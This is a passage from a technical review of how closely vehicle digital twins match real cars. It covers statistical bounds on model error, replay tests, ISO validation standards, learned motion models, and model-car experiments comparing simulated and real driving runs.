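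The limit also holds only if the wheels can deliver what the controller requests. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, 2024) simulated lane changes at 30 to 50 km/h with a research vehicle that steers, drives and brakes each of its four wheels separately. They weakened or disabled some of these actuators and varied the road and the manoeuvre. Across these simulations, the largest deviation from the planned path ranged from 1.5 cm to 1.79 m, even though the controller was working throughout and the simulation left out sensor noise and delays.

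### When the software has two options

Feedback that keeps a car on a path cannot help when the driving software chooses different paths in two runs. The software often has to pick one of a few separate manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle or staying behind it. In most cases only two options are promising, according to *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020).

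Suppose a car at 25 m/s comes up behind a slower lorry, and its software changes lane if the gap in the next lane is at least 30 m and brakes otherwise. The real gap is 30.1 m, but in the twin it is 29.9 m because the virtual car's position is off by 20 cm. The real car changes lane while its twin brakes at 2 m/s². Three seconds later they are a lane apart and 9 m apart along the road.

No bound of the general kind limits this enlargement, because two states on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close and still lead to different manoeuvres. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) proves a version of this for a vehicle that steers around an obstacle using a learned estimate of its position. The vehicle passes the obstacle on one side from some starting points and on the opposite side from others. Arbitrarily small errors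 in the estimate can change the outcome at a set of points between these two groups.

A more accurate twin makes such splits rarer but not smaller. If the gap to the next car is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 50 m, an error of 20 cm reverses the choice in 0.5% of runs. An error of 10 cm reverses it in 0.25%, and the cars still end up 9 m apart in those runs. The share is much higher if a test programme concentrates on scenarios near the threshold. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe simulators that produce different outcomes when engineers repeat a run, and treat this as a complication in measuring the reality gap, separate from the gap itself. Near a threshold, this variation may also cause a split, so a single split between a real run and its twin may say little about the motion model.

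Software can make the threshold less abrupt. The 2020 paper on motion planning describes a combined manoeuvre for undecided cases that keeps both options open, so the real and virtual cars can stay close together until the software chooses one.

### A bound from random samples

The formulas so far need to know what is wrong with the twin. Statistics can provide a limit without that knowledge. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the gap between a robot and its model over one time step:

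1. Draw a state and a command at random from a fixed distribution.
2. Bring the real robot into that state, give it the command and measure its state one model step later.
3. Compute the model's prediction for the same state and command, and take the distance between the two results.
4. Repeat this N times and keep the largest distance.

With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new sample from the same distribution exceeds the largest distance among the N samples with probability at most ε.

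Let q be the gap that a new sample exceeds with probability ε. The largest of N gaps is below q only if all N are, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. Otherwise the largest gap is at least q, so a new sample exceeds it with probability at most ε. The argument requires no knowledge of the robot's physics or the shape of the distribution.

For ε = 0.05, the chance that all N samples miss the largest 5% of gaps is 0.95^N, which falls below 5% at N = 59 and below 1% at N = 90. A smaller ε requires many more samples.

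| Allowed chance ε that a new gap is larger | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

### What the bound assumes

The samples must be independent. Fifty-nine measurements taken at ten per second in one drive cover about six seconds on one piece of road, with one set of tyres at one temperature, so they are close to being a single sample. If 59 measurements come from six drives and those within a drive are nearly identical, the confidence is nearer to 26% than 95%. To keep their samples independent, Akella and colleagues sent the robot to a new random position before each measurement. Afterwards they let it run on under the random command so that the next sample would start from somewhere unrelated.

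The bound also requires that conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples, so samples from dry asphalt cannot support a bound for rain. The distributions can differ even on the same floor, because Akella and colleagues drew commands at random, whereas a controller chooses them according to the situation and may brake hard mostly when an obstacle is near. If some conditions with large gaps are ten times as common in use as in sampling, an ε of 5% can become 50%.

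The gap covers only one step of a prediction. Engineers have to add up the gaps over the horizon with the recursion above, because from the second step on the model starts from its own slightly wrong state. They also have to add up the chances of exceeding the bound at each step. With a 5% chance per step, the limit over 30 steps is 150%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. For a 95% chance that all 30 steps stay within the bound, ε must be about 0.17%, which takes 1,796 samples at 95% confidence. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) also adds probabilities over time to put a tube around a predicted trajectory. The tube's radius grows with the horizon, but only with the square root of time when λ is 1, because the paper assumes random disturbances that partly cancel.

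Akella and colleagues make a similar assumption when they apply their measured gap. They add a random disturbance no larger than the gap to each simulated step and test the controller against this noisier model. Thirty disturbances drawn uniformly from −g to g typically add up to about 3g. A constant bias of g, such as one caused by a misaligned wheel, adds up to 30g over the same thirty steps without exceeding the measured limit at any step.

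### The hardware demonstrations

Akella and colleagues tried the method on small wheeled robots in Georgia Tech's Robotarium test bed and on a four-legged walking robot. They modeled both as a unicycle, a point that moves forward and turns on command.

On the Robotarium, they collected 2,400 samples and used the first 600 to compute a gap of 0.198 per 0.033 s step. Fewer than 0.5% of the gaps in the full set were larger, consistent with the theorem's bound at 95% confidence. For the walking robot, they used 100 samples, enough to limit the share of larger gaps to 3% at the same confidence. They then tuned controllers on the noisier model until none of 300 random simulated tasks ended in a collision. By the same theorem, this means at least 99% success in simulation with 95% confidence. In each task, the robot had to reach a goal in a small arena among fixed obstacles and, on the Robotarium,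 three moving ones.

Both controllers succeeded on the real machines without further tuning, in all 40 test runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the walking robot. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7% on the Robotarium and 26% on the walking robot.

The robots reached their goals because feedback corrected them along the way, so the results support the controllers more than the model's predicted paths. The Robotarium's robots drive at no more than 0.2 m/s, or 6.6 mm per step. The gap is measured with a distance that mixes metres and radians, so a gap of 0.198 in one step must come mostly from heading or measurement errors. Added up over the 200 steps of a task, it comes to about 40 in an arena 3.2 m long and 2 m wide, so a worst-case path prediction allows the robot to be anywhere. With a 0.5% chance per step of a gap larger than 0.198, engineers should also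 expect one in a typical 200-step run.

### Sampling whole trajectories

Engineers can avoid adding up errors step by step by treating an entire run as one sample. They drive 59 independent runs, record the largest distance between the car and its twin in each, and keep the largest of the 59. With 95% confidence, a new run from the same distribution then has at least a 95% probability of staying within that distance throughout. The method requires one real drive per sample.

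*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) develops this into a method that keeps the engineers' model and adds uncertainty to its inputs, disturbances and measurements. A program searches for the smallest uncertainty that lets the model reproduce all N recorded runs. If the program adjusts d uncertainty sizes, the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least 1 − d/(N + 1). With d = 1, the paper's stronger bound reduces to the formula of Akella and colleagues. Adjusting more sizes can fit the data more tightly but needs more runs for the same guarantee.

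A model can cover the measured position at each instant separately, or it can cover the whole sequence. When it covers each instant separately, the allowed region may contain every recorded point even though the model cannot connect them. In their simulations of a pendulum and a small drone, models fitted instant by instant reproduced none of the unseen runs as complete sequences, although the allowed regions were almost the same size as those of models fitted to whole runs. Coverage at each instant is enough to show that a car never enters a forbidden area, but it is too weak for a property that depends on the order of events.

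Lützow and colleagues also used measured data from an industrial robot arm. A model built from 200 recorded half-second windows covered about 98% of unseen windows. The unseen windows came from the same 34 recorded movements, so the experiment did not test new operating conditions. They state that their guarantee lapses when conditions change, and that if engineers design test runs to excite the system, the guarantee holds for runs of that design and not for ordinary operation. The limitation is general, and *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) makes the same point about instant-by-instant coverage, which engineers can check for the samples they have but cannot prove.

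Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, computed all the places an automated car could occupy, and all those the surrounding traffic could occupy, given limits on sensor noise, disturbances and the starting state. A planned manoeuvre counts as safe if the two sets of places never overlap. They tested the method on a real car at Carnegie Mellon University. The guarantee covers only the uncertainties included in the model. For example, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) models a small F1/10 race car with a bicycle model that leaves out drag and friction, and uses limits on speed and heading in their place.

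Limits that are too wide are also a problem, because no manoeuvre is safe if the car could be anywhere. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes the same effect in methods that certify a success rate by combining many simulated runs with a few real ones. In these methods, a cautious assumption about the gap between simulation and reality directly weakens the result. For one of them, the best simulator is one that differs from reality by the same amount in every run. By that standard, a twin that always stops 0.5 m too early is more useful than one whose stopping error varies between −0.3 and 0.3 m, because engineers can correct for a constant error.

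### Gaps that vary with the state

A single limit on the gap is looser than necessary in most situations if the model is poor in only a few. In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) instead use a simulation-gap function γ(x, u), which gives a separate limit for each state x and command u. They cover the range of states with a fine grid, run a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator for one step from every grid point with every command, and fit a function that lies above all the measured gaps. To cover the states between grid points, they add a margin equal to the grid spacing times a constant that limits how quickly the gap can change between states.

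Given that constant, the limit holds for every state in the range, with no ε. In practice the constant is estimated from a finite number of samples, so the limit is only as reliable as that estimate. A finer grid gives a tighter limit. For a simulated pendulum, reducing the grid spacing to a fifth lowered the largest gap in angular velocity from 0.20 to 0.06 per step.

A wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator hit an obstacle when its controller relied on the simple model alone, and reached its target when the controller allowed for the gap. As a path prediction, however, the function was coarse, allowing about 6 cm of position error per 0.01 s step, in which the robot can move at most 1 cm. It also barely varied with the state or the command, so for this robot it was nearly constant. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural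 network instead of a function whose form has to be chosen in advance. For the robot in that paper, the margin for untested points works out at about 0.2 m, on top of a fitted gap of up to 0.11 m, in a step that covers at most 0.3 m.

The 2024 method treats the simulator as deterministic, so the same start and commands always give the same result. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) reports that the 2024 controller collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same state in a simulator with random variation. The new method repeats each one-step experiment 1,000 times, compares the model with the average result and widens the limit to allow for the uncertainty of that average. Its controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

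The formal guarantee of 95.95% is weaker than this result because it covers only the average trajectory, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. Sangeerth and colleagues leave guarantees for the true trajectory to future work, along with measuring the gap from real-world data.

For digital twins, the lack of real data is the larger limitation. All three papers measure how far a simple model is from a detailed simulator and assume that the simulator is close to reality. The distance between the simple model and a real car is at most the sum of two gaps, one from model to simulator and one from simulator to car. A simulation-gap function bounds the first gap. When the detailed simulator is itself the twin, its prediction error is the second gap, which engineers can measure only by driving the car.

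## Replaying recorded commands: tests of the motion model alone

The simplest way to measure how far a twin is from a real car is an open-loop replay, in which no driving software takes part:

1. Fit the car with a satellite and inertial unit, which measures position, heading and speed, and with a logger that reads the steering, throttle and brake signals from the car's internal data network.
2. Align the clocks of the two recorders.
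3. Set the twin to a state measured during the drive, feed it the recorded inputs and let it run freely to the horizon.
4. Compute the errors, then restart the twin from a later measured state.

In *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) restarted their models every 100 ms and predicted the next 5 s each time. A one-minute drive then yields about 550 predictions, although consecutive ones cover almost the same stretch of driving.

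### Which inputs to replay

The choice of recorded inputs determines which parts of the twin the replay tests. Aertssen and colleagues drove a Nissan Leaf and gave their models the steering-wheel angle and the measured rate of change of speed. Their test therefore covers the car's response to steering but not its stopping distance, because it doesn't use throttle or brake inputs. If engineers instead feed in the measured motor torque and brake pressure, the replay also tests how the car responds to them. Feeding in the commands tests the actuators as well.

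Pan and colleagues predicted the speed of their electric sedan during parking manoeuvres with an RMSE of 0.24 km/h from measured actuator signals, 0.23 km/h from commands passed through fitted actuator models, and 0.61 km/h from commands converted with fixed factors. Predictions from commands with fitted models were slightly better than those from measured signals because the brake model had been tuned on the car's predicted speed, so its errors partly offset those of the vehicle model. Across 15 candidate actuator models, how well a candidate reproduced its own signal was almost unrelated to how well the whole chain predicted the car's speed, with a correlation of 0.07. The motor model that best fitted the recorded torque made the speed prediction unstable.

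A replay can't show how driving software would react. The recorded steering includes corrections the driver made for the real car's position. Once the twin drifts, it receives the same corrections in the wrong place, whereas in a closed loop the software would respond to the twin's own position.

### Standard manoeuvres and tolerance bands

Vehicle engineers have used a small set of manoeuvres for decades, each of which brings out a different part of the motion model.

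| Manoeuvre | What the driver or steering robot does | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steady circle | Drives a circle at a series of constant speeds | Balance of grip between front and rear tyres |
| Step steer | Turns the wheel quickly to a fixed angle and holds it | Delay and overshoot of the turning motion |
| Sine with dwell | Steers one way and then the other, pausing at the second peak | Stability near the limit of grip |
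| Straight braking | Brakes hard on a straight road | Brake delay, brake force and tyre grip |

ISO 19364 (International Organization for Standardization, 2016) sets out a method for comparing a simulation of steady circular driving with measurements of an existing passenger car. Engineers filter the measured data and draw cross plots, which show one quantity against another, such as steering-wheel angle against sideways acceleration. They then use the standard's tolerances to calculate boundary points on either side of the measured curve, and overlay the simulated curve. If the simulated curve stays within the boundaries, the simulation is valid for this type of test on variants of the measured car.

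ISO 19365 (ISO, 2016) covers the sine-with-dwell test, which engineers typically use to assess electronic stability control. The steady-circle validation must come first. ISO 19585 (ISO, 2019) uses the same idea of a band around measured curves for heavy vehicles on a steady circle, and engineers must repeat the validation when the vehicle's configuration or key parameters change.

A steady-circle cross plot shows neither time nor position, so a twin's curve can lie inside the band even if a small, constant error in sideways acceleration puts its position off by metres within 5 s. Aertssen and colleagues note that researchers have mostly judged vehicle models by acceleration and turning rate and have paid less attention to position. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that no standardised procedure exists for validating a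 vehicle dynamics model. The ISO standards cover only single manoeuvres.

ISO/TS 18571 gives a score instead of a band. It rates how well two curves over time match, from 0 to 1, by combining how close they are, how far one lags the other, and how well their sizes and slopes agree. Pan and colleagues replayed the commands from all 16 of their parking tests and obtained 0.83 for speed and 0.89 for turning rate, both "Good" on the ISO scale. Sideways acceleration scored 0.72, which is "Fair". They had fitted the model to the same 16 tests, so these scores describe how well it reproduces drives it was fitted to.

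### Physics models with fitted parameters

Fitting the parameters of a physics model requires workshop measurements as well as track tests. Aertssen and colleagues weighed the Leaf on four scales, raised its front axle to find the height of the centre of gravity, and turned its front wheels on turntables to find the steering ratio, which is 17.3. They took the moment of inertia from published work on a similar Leaf. They found that the steering-wheel signal was off by 2.7°. That is only 0.16° at the front wheels, but by the kinematic formula it would shift the predicted position by about 3 m after 5 s at 16 m/s.

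Aertssen and colleagues measured cornering stiffness both on the driven car and on its tyres in a test machine. The two values nearly agreed at the rear, but at the front the value from the car was only 42% of the tyre-machine value, because the steering system flexes and the body rolls. A model using the tyre-machine value at the front would not reproduce the car's understeer, its tendency to turn wider as speed rises. They scaled the tyre curves to match the car.

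They then compared a kinematic model, a dynamic model with linear tyres, and a dynamic model with nonlinear tyres and load transfer between the axles. The nonlinear tyre model is the Magic Formula, a standard curve that is fitted to measured tyre forces and flattens as the tyre reaches its grip limit.

| Leaf manoeuvre | Kinematic | Linear tyres | Nonlinear tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight, 4 m/s | 0.33 m | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
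| Circle, 1.5 m/s² sideways (about 6 m/s) | 0.41 m | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
| Circle, 4 m/s² sideways (about 10 m/s) | 1.21 m | 0.30 m | 0.34 m |
| Circle, 6 m/s² sideways (about 12 m/s) | 2.94 m | 0.46 m | 0.68 m |
| Circle, then braking to a standstill | 0.52 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Three U-turns, 4 to 6 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.16 m | 0.16 m |
| 16 m/s, roundabout at 5 m/s, 16 m/s | 0.83 m | 0.14 m | 0.15 m |

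The figures are lateral RMSE values, calculated from errors averaged over each 5 s prediction. Every prediction starts with no error, so the error at 5 s is larger than the average. If the error grows with the square of time, it ends at three times its average, and even the linear model would be more than 1 m off after 5 s on the fastest circle.

The kinematic model was two to six times worse than the dynamic models in most manoeuvres, whereas Kong and colleagues had found the two kinds similarly accurate over short horizons. On the fastest circle, both dynamic models predicted too wide a path, and the one with the more detailed tyre model was less accurate. Aertssen and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy partly to the grip they had measured on the tyre machine, which may differ from the grip on the test track. Extra parameters help only if engineers can measure them under the conditions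 of the drive.

Racing teams fit similar models but usually test them with the driving software running. In *R-CARLA*, Brunner, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) replaced the vehicle physics of the CARLA simulator with a dynamic single-track model and a nonlinear tyre formula. They compared both versions with a half-size gokart that drove itself around one track, and reported that the new model reduced the dynamics gap by 42%, the average of three reductions. The difference between simulation and reality fell by 81% for lap time (from 5.48 to 1.03 s), by 34% for the largest deviation from the planned line (from 1.12 to 0.73 m), and by 11% for the average deviation (from 0.21 to 0.18 m).

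The 42% includes both errors in the motion model and errors in the software's estimate of the vehicle's position. When Brunner and colleagues gave the controller the exact simulated position, the lap-time difference fell to 0.46 s, but the difference in average deviation rose to 0.54 m. That is more than twice the figure for CARLA's original physics, which they had run with the estimated position. The difference in average deviation also doesn't measure how far apart the two paths are. If a real gokart runs 0.3 m left of the line and its twin runs 0.3 m right of it, their average deviations are equal but their paths are 0.6 m apart.

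Musiu, Iacovacci and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing*, built a twin of a full-size Dallara race car and fitted its tyre model to forces estimated from track data. They compared the fastest simulated lap of the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi with the fastest real one. The cars' deviations from the planned line differed by 0.14 m (RMSE) and at most 0.60 m, and their speeds by 0.46 m/s (RMSE). Feedback kept both cars near the same line throughout the lap, so these small errors can't be compared with errors from replaying recorded commands. The lap times were almost equal, at 58.76 and 58.83 s, but Musiu and colleagues warn against treating this as a perfect match, because a lap time combines many effects.

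In the twin, the car turned in too early in three bends because its controller overestimated how much braking or accelerating reduces cornering grip. The real car later made the same error.

### Learned models

A learned model needs no workshop measurements, but the recorded drives have to contain every effect it should reproduce. Pan and colleagues recorded four kinds of parking manoeuvre four times each and tested the model on repeats left out of training. Each prediction covered a complete manoeuvre of 21 to 64 s without correction from measurements. The RMSE was 0.33 km/h for speed, in manoeuvres that reached only 3 km/h, and about 0.6° per second for turning rate. If the speed error had the same sign throughout, it would add 9 cm of position error every second.

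One-step-ahead errors were nearly the same in all tests. The differences between tests came from occasional errors when the vehicle changed speed, which grew over the rest of the run. The error was still falling when Pan and colleagues increased the training data from 4 to 12 drives, so they expect more recordings to improve the model.

Short tests understate the errors of learned models. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) compared a kinematic bicycle model, a physics-based learned model and a Transformer, a type of neural network, on asphalt drives not used in training. All three had fairly small errors after one step, but after ten steps even the Transformer, the most accurate, was off by 20 to 30 cm, which is enough to cause trouble for a controller when little grip is left.

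Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, trained a recurrent neural network to predict a car's next speed from its recent speeds and commands. They used about 92,000 samples from 1:10 scale cars driving at up to 4 m/s, and added an equal number of all-zero samples so that a stationary car with no command would stay still. On a figure-eight track, the network matched a real car's measured speed more closely than a kinematic model did, but Zhang and colleagues give no error in metres. The paths of the car and both models were nearly identical, but this is weak evidence for either model because each ran with a controller that steered it back to the track.

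### Physics models with a learned correction

In a third approach, a physics model makes the first prediction and a learned model estimates its error. *Residual Learning towards High-fidelity Vehicle Dynamics Modeling with Transformer* (2025) traces the method to a 2021 system from Baidu's Apollo driving project. Ye, Huang and colleagues applied it to lane changes near 100 km/h in *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity* (2026). They recorded 44 lane changes and two slaloms and kept six of the 46 recordings for the final test. The models took measured steering and speed as inputs, so this replay also left out throttle and brakes.

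Their model corrects the sideways acceleration and the turning rate at each 0.01 s step. The two must agree closely, because the car's sideways speed changes at a rate equal to the sideways acceleration minus the product of forward speed and turning rate. At 100 km/h, a constant error of 0.1° per second in the turning rate alone produces an error of about 0.2 m/s in sideways speed after 4.5 s.

A model that is accurate one step ahead can still accumulate error over many steps. Ye and colleagues therefore trained their model on 100-step runs in which it continued from its own predictions, and penalised the accumulated error in sideways speed. They compared it with a version trained to predict only one step ahead and an adaptation of Deep Dynamics, in which a network estimates the physical parameters.

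| Model | Lateral RMSE over manoeuvres of 4 to 5 s | Lateral RMSE over one 24 s recording |
|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 1.24 m | 25.4 m |
| Physics with learned parameters | 0.60 m | 21.7 m |
| Learned correction, trained on 1 step | 0.93 m | 6.1 m |
| Learned correction, trained on 100 steps | 0.48 m | 2.8 m |
| The same, also trained on position and heading | 0.45 m | 2.1 m |

When Ye and colleagues gave the models a new measurement at every step, the model with learned parameters had a sideways-speed error of 0.005 m/s, less than half that of the 100-step correction. But after 24 s without measurements, its position error was about eight times that of the 100-step correction.

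The reference in this experiment is weaker than the Leaf's. Ye and colleagues calculated the "real" position and heading by adding up the recorded motion instead of measuring them independently. A constant sensor error would therefore affect both the training data and the reference, and the comparison would not reveal it. The model's uncertainty estimates were also too narrow in places. A band of three standard deviations around each prediction should contain nearly all the measured values, but over one second it contained 92% of the lateral positions and only 69% of the headings.

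### Where the error concentrates

The Leaf's errors grew with sideways acceleration, and other tests near the limit of grip also show large differences. In the first bend at Yas Marina, where the Dallara's rear tyres often slide, the simulated car began to slide slightly earlier than the real one. Musiu and colleagues attribute this mainly to turbo lag in the real engine, which made the real car accelerate later in the bend. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real J-turns, in which a car spins until it is moving almost sideways. The largest angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel was 87.6° in reality and about 85° in simulation. But the real car reached only 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in simulation, so the similar angles do not test the simulated tyre forces at the higher speed.

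Grip also changes during a drive. Musiu and colleagues modelled the Dallara's brake temperature because cold carbon discs have less friction. Their model greatly overestimated disc temperature in the first two braking events and agreed with the measurements only once the brakes were warm. A replay that starts with warm brakes would not reveal this error.

Load matters most for trucks. *Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation* (2025) describes tests with a truck that weighed 15 t with one payload and 31 t with another. A twin that assumed 15 t when the truck weighed 31 t would predict about twice the real acceleration for the same engine force. The researchers designed a short sequence of accelerating and braking that let them estimate the mass to within 3.9%. An error of that size would still put the twin about 1.5 m off after 5 s of braking at 3 m/s². They allowed no gear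 changes during the test, so the result doesn't show how accurate a model is while a gear change interrupts the driving force. Aertssen and colleagues expect larger position errors for trucks than for cars, partly because trucks have to predict further ahead.

Motion is hard to measure at walking pace. Pan and colleagues left moments below about 0.5 km/h out of their main error figures because their sedan's wheel sensors can't resolve such low speeds. Aertssen and colleagues replaced any speed below 3 m/s with 3 m/s in the slip-angle formula to keep it usable near standstill.

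Flat-road models leave out slopes and bumps. Musiu and colleagues began with a flat track, found it too coarse, and moved first to banked bends and then to a detailed 3D surface. *Beyond the Plane* (2026) adds the effect of road shape to a flat model as external forces and moments, so engineers can keep their existing vehicle model. Off the road, the error can be serious. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) reports a failure at a ridge followed by a turn in a physical test with a single-track model. The researchers then replayed 52,146 runs of 4 s, with a detailed simulation as the reference, and found that a model of the vehicle as one rigid body overshot the turn less.

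Several truck studies also use a simulator, not a real truck, as the reference. *nuTruck* (2026) compares a truck model with the commercial simulator TruckSim over 15 s and finds close agreement. *High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) replays 5 s drives from the simulator BeamNG.tech, including some on snowy slopes. The physics model was less accurate than the learned model even when given the true friction value. In reverse, the learned model's error in the angle between tractor and trailer also became large late in the run. A reversing trailer is unstable, so small errors in this angle grow.

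### Manoeuvres the model has not seen

Most tests on held-out data use new recordings of manoeuvres that were also in the training data. Pan and colleagues held out repeats of the same four parking manoeuvres, and Ye and colleagues held out recordings from a set made up almost entirely of lane changes. Such tests show that a model has not merely memorised its training drives, but they are poor evidence of how well it would predict an emergency stop.

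Aertssen and colleagues ran a limited test of the Leaf model outside its fitted range. They fitted the cornering stiffness only to data up to 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, then drove the circle at 6 m/s². The linear model's lateral error rose from 0.30 to 0.46 m, a moderate increase for a manoeuvre of the same shape. *DynSSM* (2026) goes further in one respect, testing its learned model of a full-size autonomous Indy car on racetracks not used for training. But its predictions last only 0.6 s, over which even a constant acceleration error of 0.2 m/s² causes less than 4 cm of position error.

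None of these experiments measures how much accuracy a model loses when engineers fit it to one kind of manoeuvre and test it on another. The Leaf's front-tyre stiffness gives a reason to expect some loss, because the fitted value combines the effects of the tyre, the flexing steering and the rolling body. The proportions of those effects may change under hard braking in a bend, when the front tyres carry more weight and have to slow the car as well as turn it.

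## Small vehicles run in the laboratory and in the twin

A replay tests only the motion model. To check whether a whole driving system behaves the same in the twin as in reality, engineers run the same software through the same scenario once with the real vehicle and once in the twin, then compare the two runs. These paired tests are slow and expensive with a full-size car, and dangerous if it might crash, so several research groups use model cars in a laboratory.

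In the most detailed of these studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) built all four arrangements, from fully simulated to fully real, for one small car.

### One car, two rooms, two driving systems

The car is a Donkey Car, an open-source model car, and its depth sensor reaches 5 m. Its twin runs in a simulator built on the Unity game engine. Lambertenghi and colleagues photographed the laboratory floor to texture the virtual one, and laid out the virtual lanes from measurements of the real markings. Motion-capture cameras recorded the real car's position. To check them, the researchers measured a known 240 mm distance between two markers and found an average error of 0.40 mm. Errors in the recorded position therefore matter far less here than with satellite positioning outdoors.

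Two systems drove the car, one at a time. One is a neural network that turns each camera image directly into driving commands. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained it on 50 laps of real driving, in which the car followed the centre line and swerved around obstacles. The other system is modular. One program groups points from the depth sensor into obstacles, a second plans a path around them, and a controller steers along that path. Unlike a system on a road car, the modular system does not have to estimate the car's position, because the motion-capture cameras supply it.

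The experiment had at least 311 runs: 126 with driving software, 95 that tested only the response to commands, and 90 that tested the sensors.

### The same commands in both cars

Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded the commands they sent to the real car and replayed them to the twin with the same timing, repeating each setting five times. To test the steering, they held the throttle constant and turned the wheels to three angles on each side. Averaged over the three angles, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right. The twin's radius was too small by 0.81 m to the left and 0.16 m to the right.

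Subtracting these errors gives the twin a radius of 0.98 m in both directions, so it steers symmetrically, unlike the real car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the twin was probably calibrated on right turns and so misses the real car's weaker steering to the left. That would explain the difference between the two sides, but not the whole error. The real car turns more widely than the twin in both directions, which could not happen if the only problem were that its wheels pointed slightly to the right when they should point straight ahead. The twin therefore also steers too sharply overall. After 1 m of an average left turn, the twin has turned 26° further than the real car and is 23 cm away from it.

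The throttle results are inconsistent. Over three seconds the real car covered 2.87 m and the twin 0.87 m more. Yet the study also reports an average speed of 0.61 m/s for the real car and a figure 0.43 m/s lower for the twin. At those speeds, the real car would have covered only 1.8 m and the twin about half a metre. The study calls the second figure a speed error, but that does not resolve the conflict. The size and even the direction of the twin's speed error therefore remain unknown.

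Braking distances agreed better, at 16 cm for the twin and 18 cm for the real car, a difference smaller than the reported spread of 6 cm.

In another test, a steering controller guided both cars along short series of target points without a camera or depth sensor. The Fréchet distance, the largest gap between two paths travelled in order, was 7 cm on a straight path, 13 cm in a curve and 38 cm in a sharp turn. The gap may have been largest in the sharp turn because the controller can compensate for a car that turns too widely only until the wheels reach their steering limit.

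### The same software in both worlds

The main track had seven bends and fitted into a 4 by 4 m square. In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight stretches shortly after a bend. In the hard one, the first obstacle stood in a bend and the second immediately after it. The researchers then moved to an unfamiliar room with a cluttered background, a different floor colour, narrower lane markings and no centre line.

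In the two scenarios on the main track, the real car made at least five runs and continued until it had succeeded at least four times. The other arrangements then had the same number of runs. In the unfamiliar room, each arrangement had three runs, and the vehicle-in-the-loop arrangement was left out. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road. The table shows failed runs and the average Fréchet distance from the real path.

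| Driving system and scenario | Real car | Fully simulated | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5, 0.53 m | 0 of 5, 0.43 m | 0 of 5, 0.27 m |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 3.25 m | 5 of 5, 3.55 m | 0 of 5, 0.30 m |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3, 3.73 m | not run | 3 of 3, 0.40 m |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5, 0.31 m | 0 of 5, 0.32 m | 0 of 5, 0.19 m |
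| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8, 1.37 m | 2 of 8, 1.49 m | 4 of 8, 0.84 m |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3, 0.37 m | not run | 0 of 3, 0.15 m |

The simulation predicted some failures that did not happen in reality and missed others that did. In the hard scenario, it produced false alarms for the camera network and false passes for the modular system. In the unfamiliar room, it produced false passes for the camera network. An engineer choosing between the two systems from the simulated runs of the hard scenario would have picked the modular one, which failed half of its real runs.

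The largest distances in the table are hard to interpret because some runs did not finish. In the hard scenario, the simulated camera network completed only 44% of the lap on average. If one recording stops halfway round a closed track and the other continues, the Fréchet distance must span the gap between the stopping point and the far side of the track. The 3.25 m therefore probably reflects the car's failure to finish more than its drift from the real path. The easy scenario, in which every run finished, is a better guide to path accuracy, but Lambertenghi and colleagues do not report how far apart two real runs were, so it is unclear how much of the 0.31 m or 0.53 m is ordinary variation.

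The counts are also small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the true failure rates were equal. That probability is 0.8% for 5 of 5 against 0 of 5, 8% for 4 of 8 against 0 of 8, and 10% for 3 of 3 against 0 of 3. The counts alone firmly establish only the camera network's failure in the hard scenario.

### Sensing error against motion error

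With the four arrangements, researchers can replace one part of the simulation at a time. In the hard scenario, the camera network still failed all 5 vehicle-in-the-loop runs, which used the real car's motion but kept the simulated pictures. It failed none of the mixed-reality runs, which used real pictures with virtual obstacles. The simulated pictures therefore caused the failures. The network had learned only from real pictures, and the simulator's looked quite different. On a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones and mixed pictures scored 0.93.

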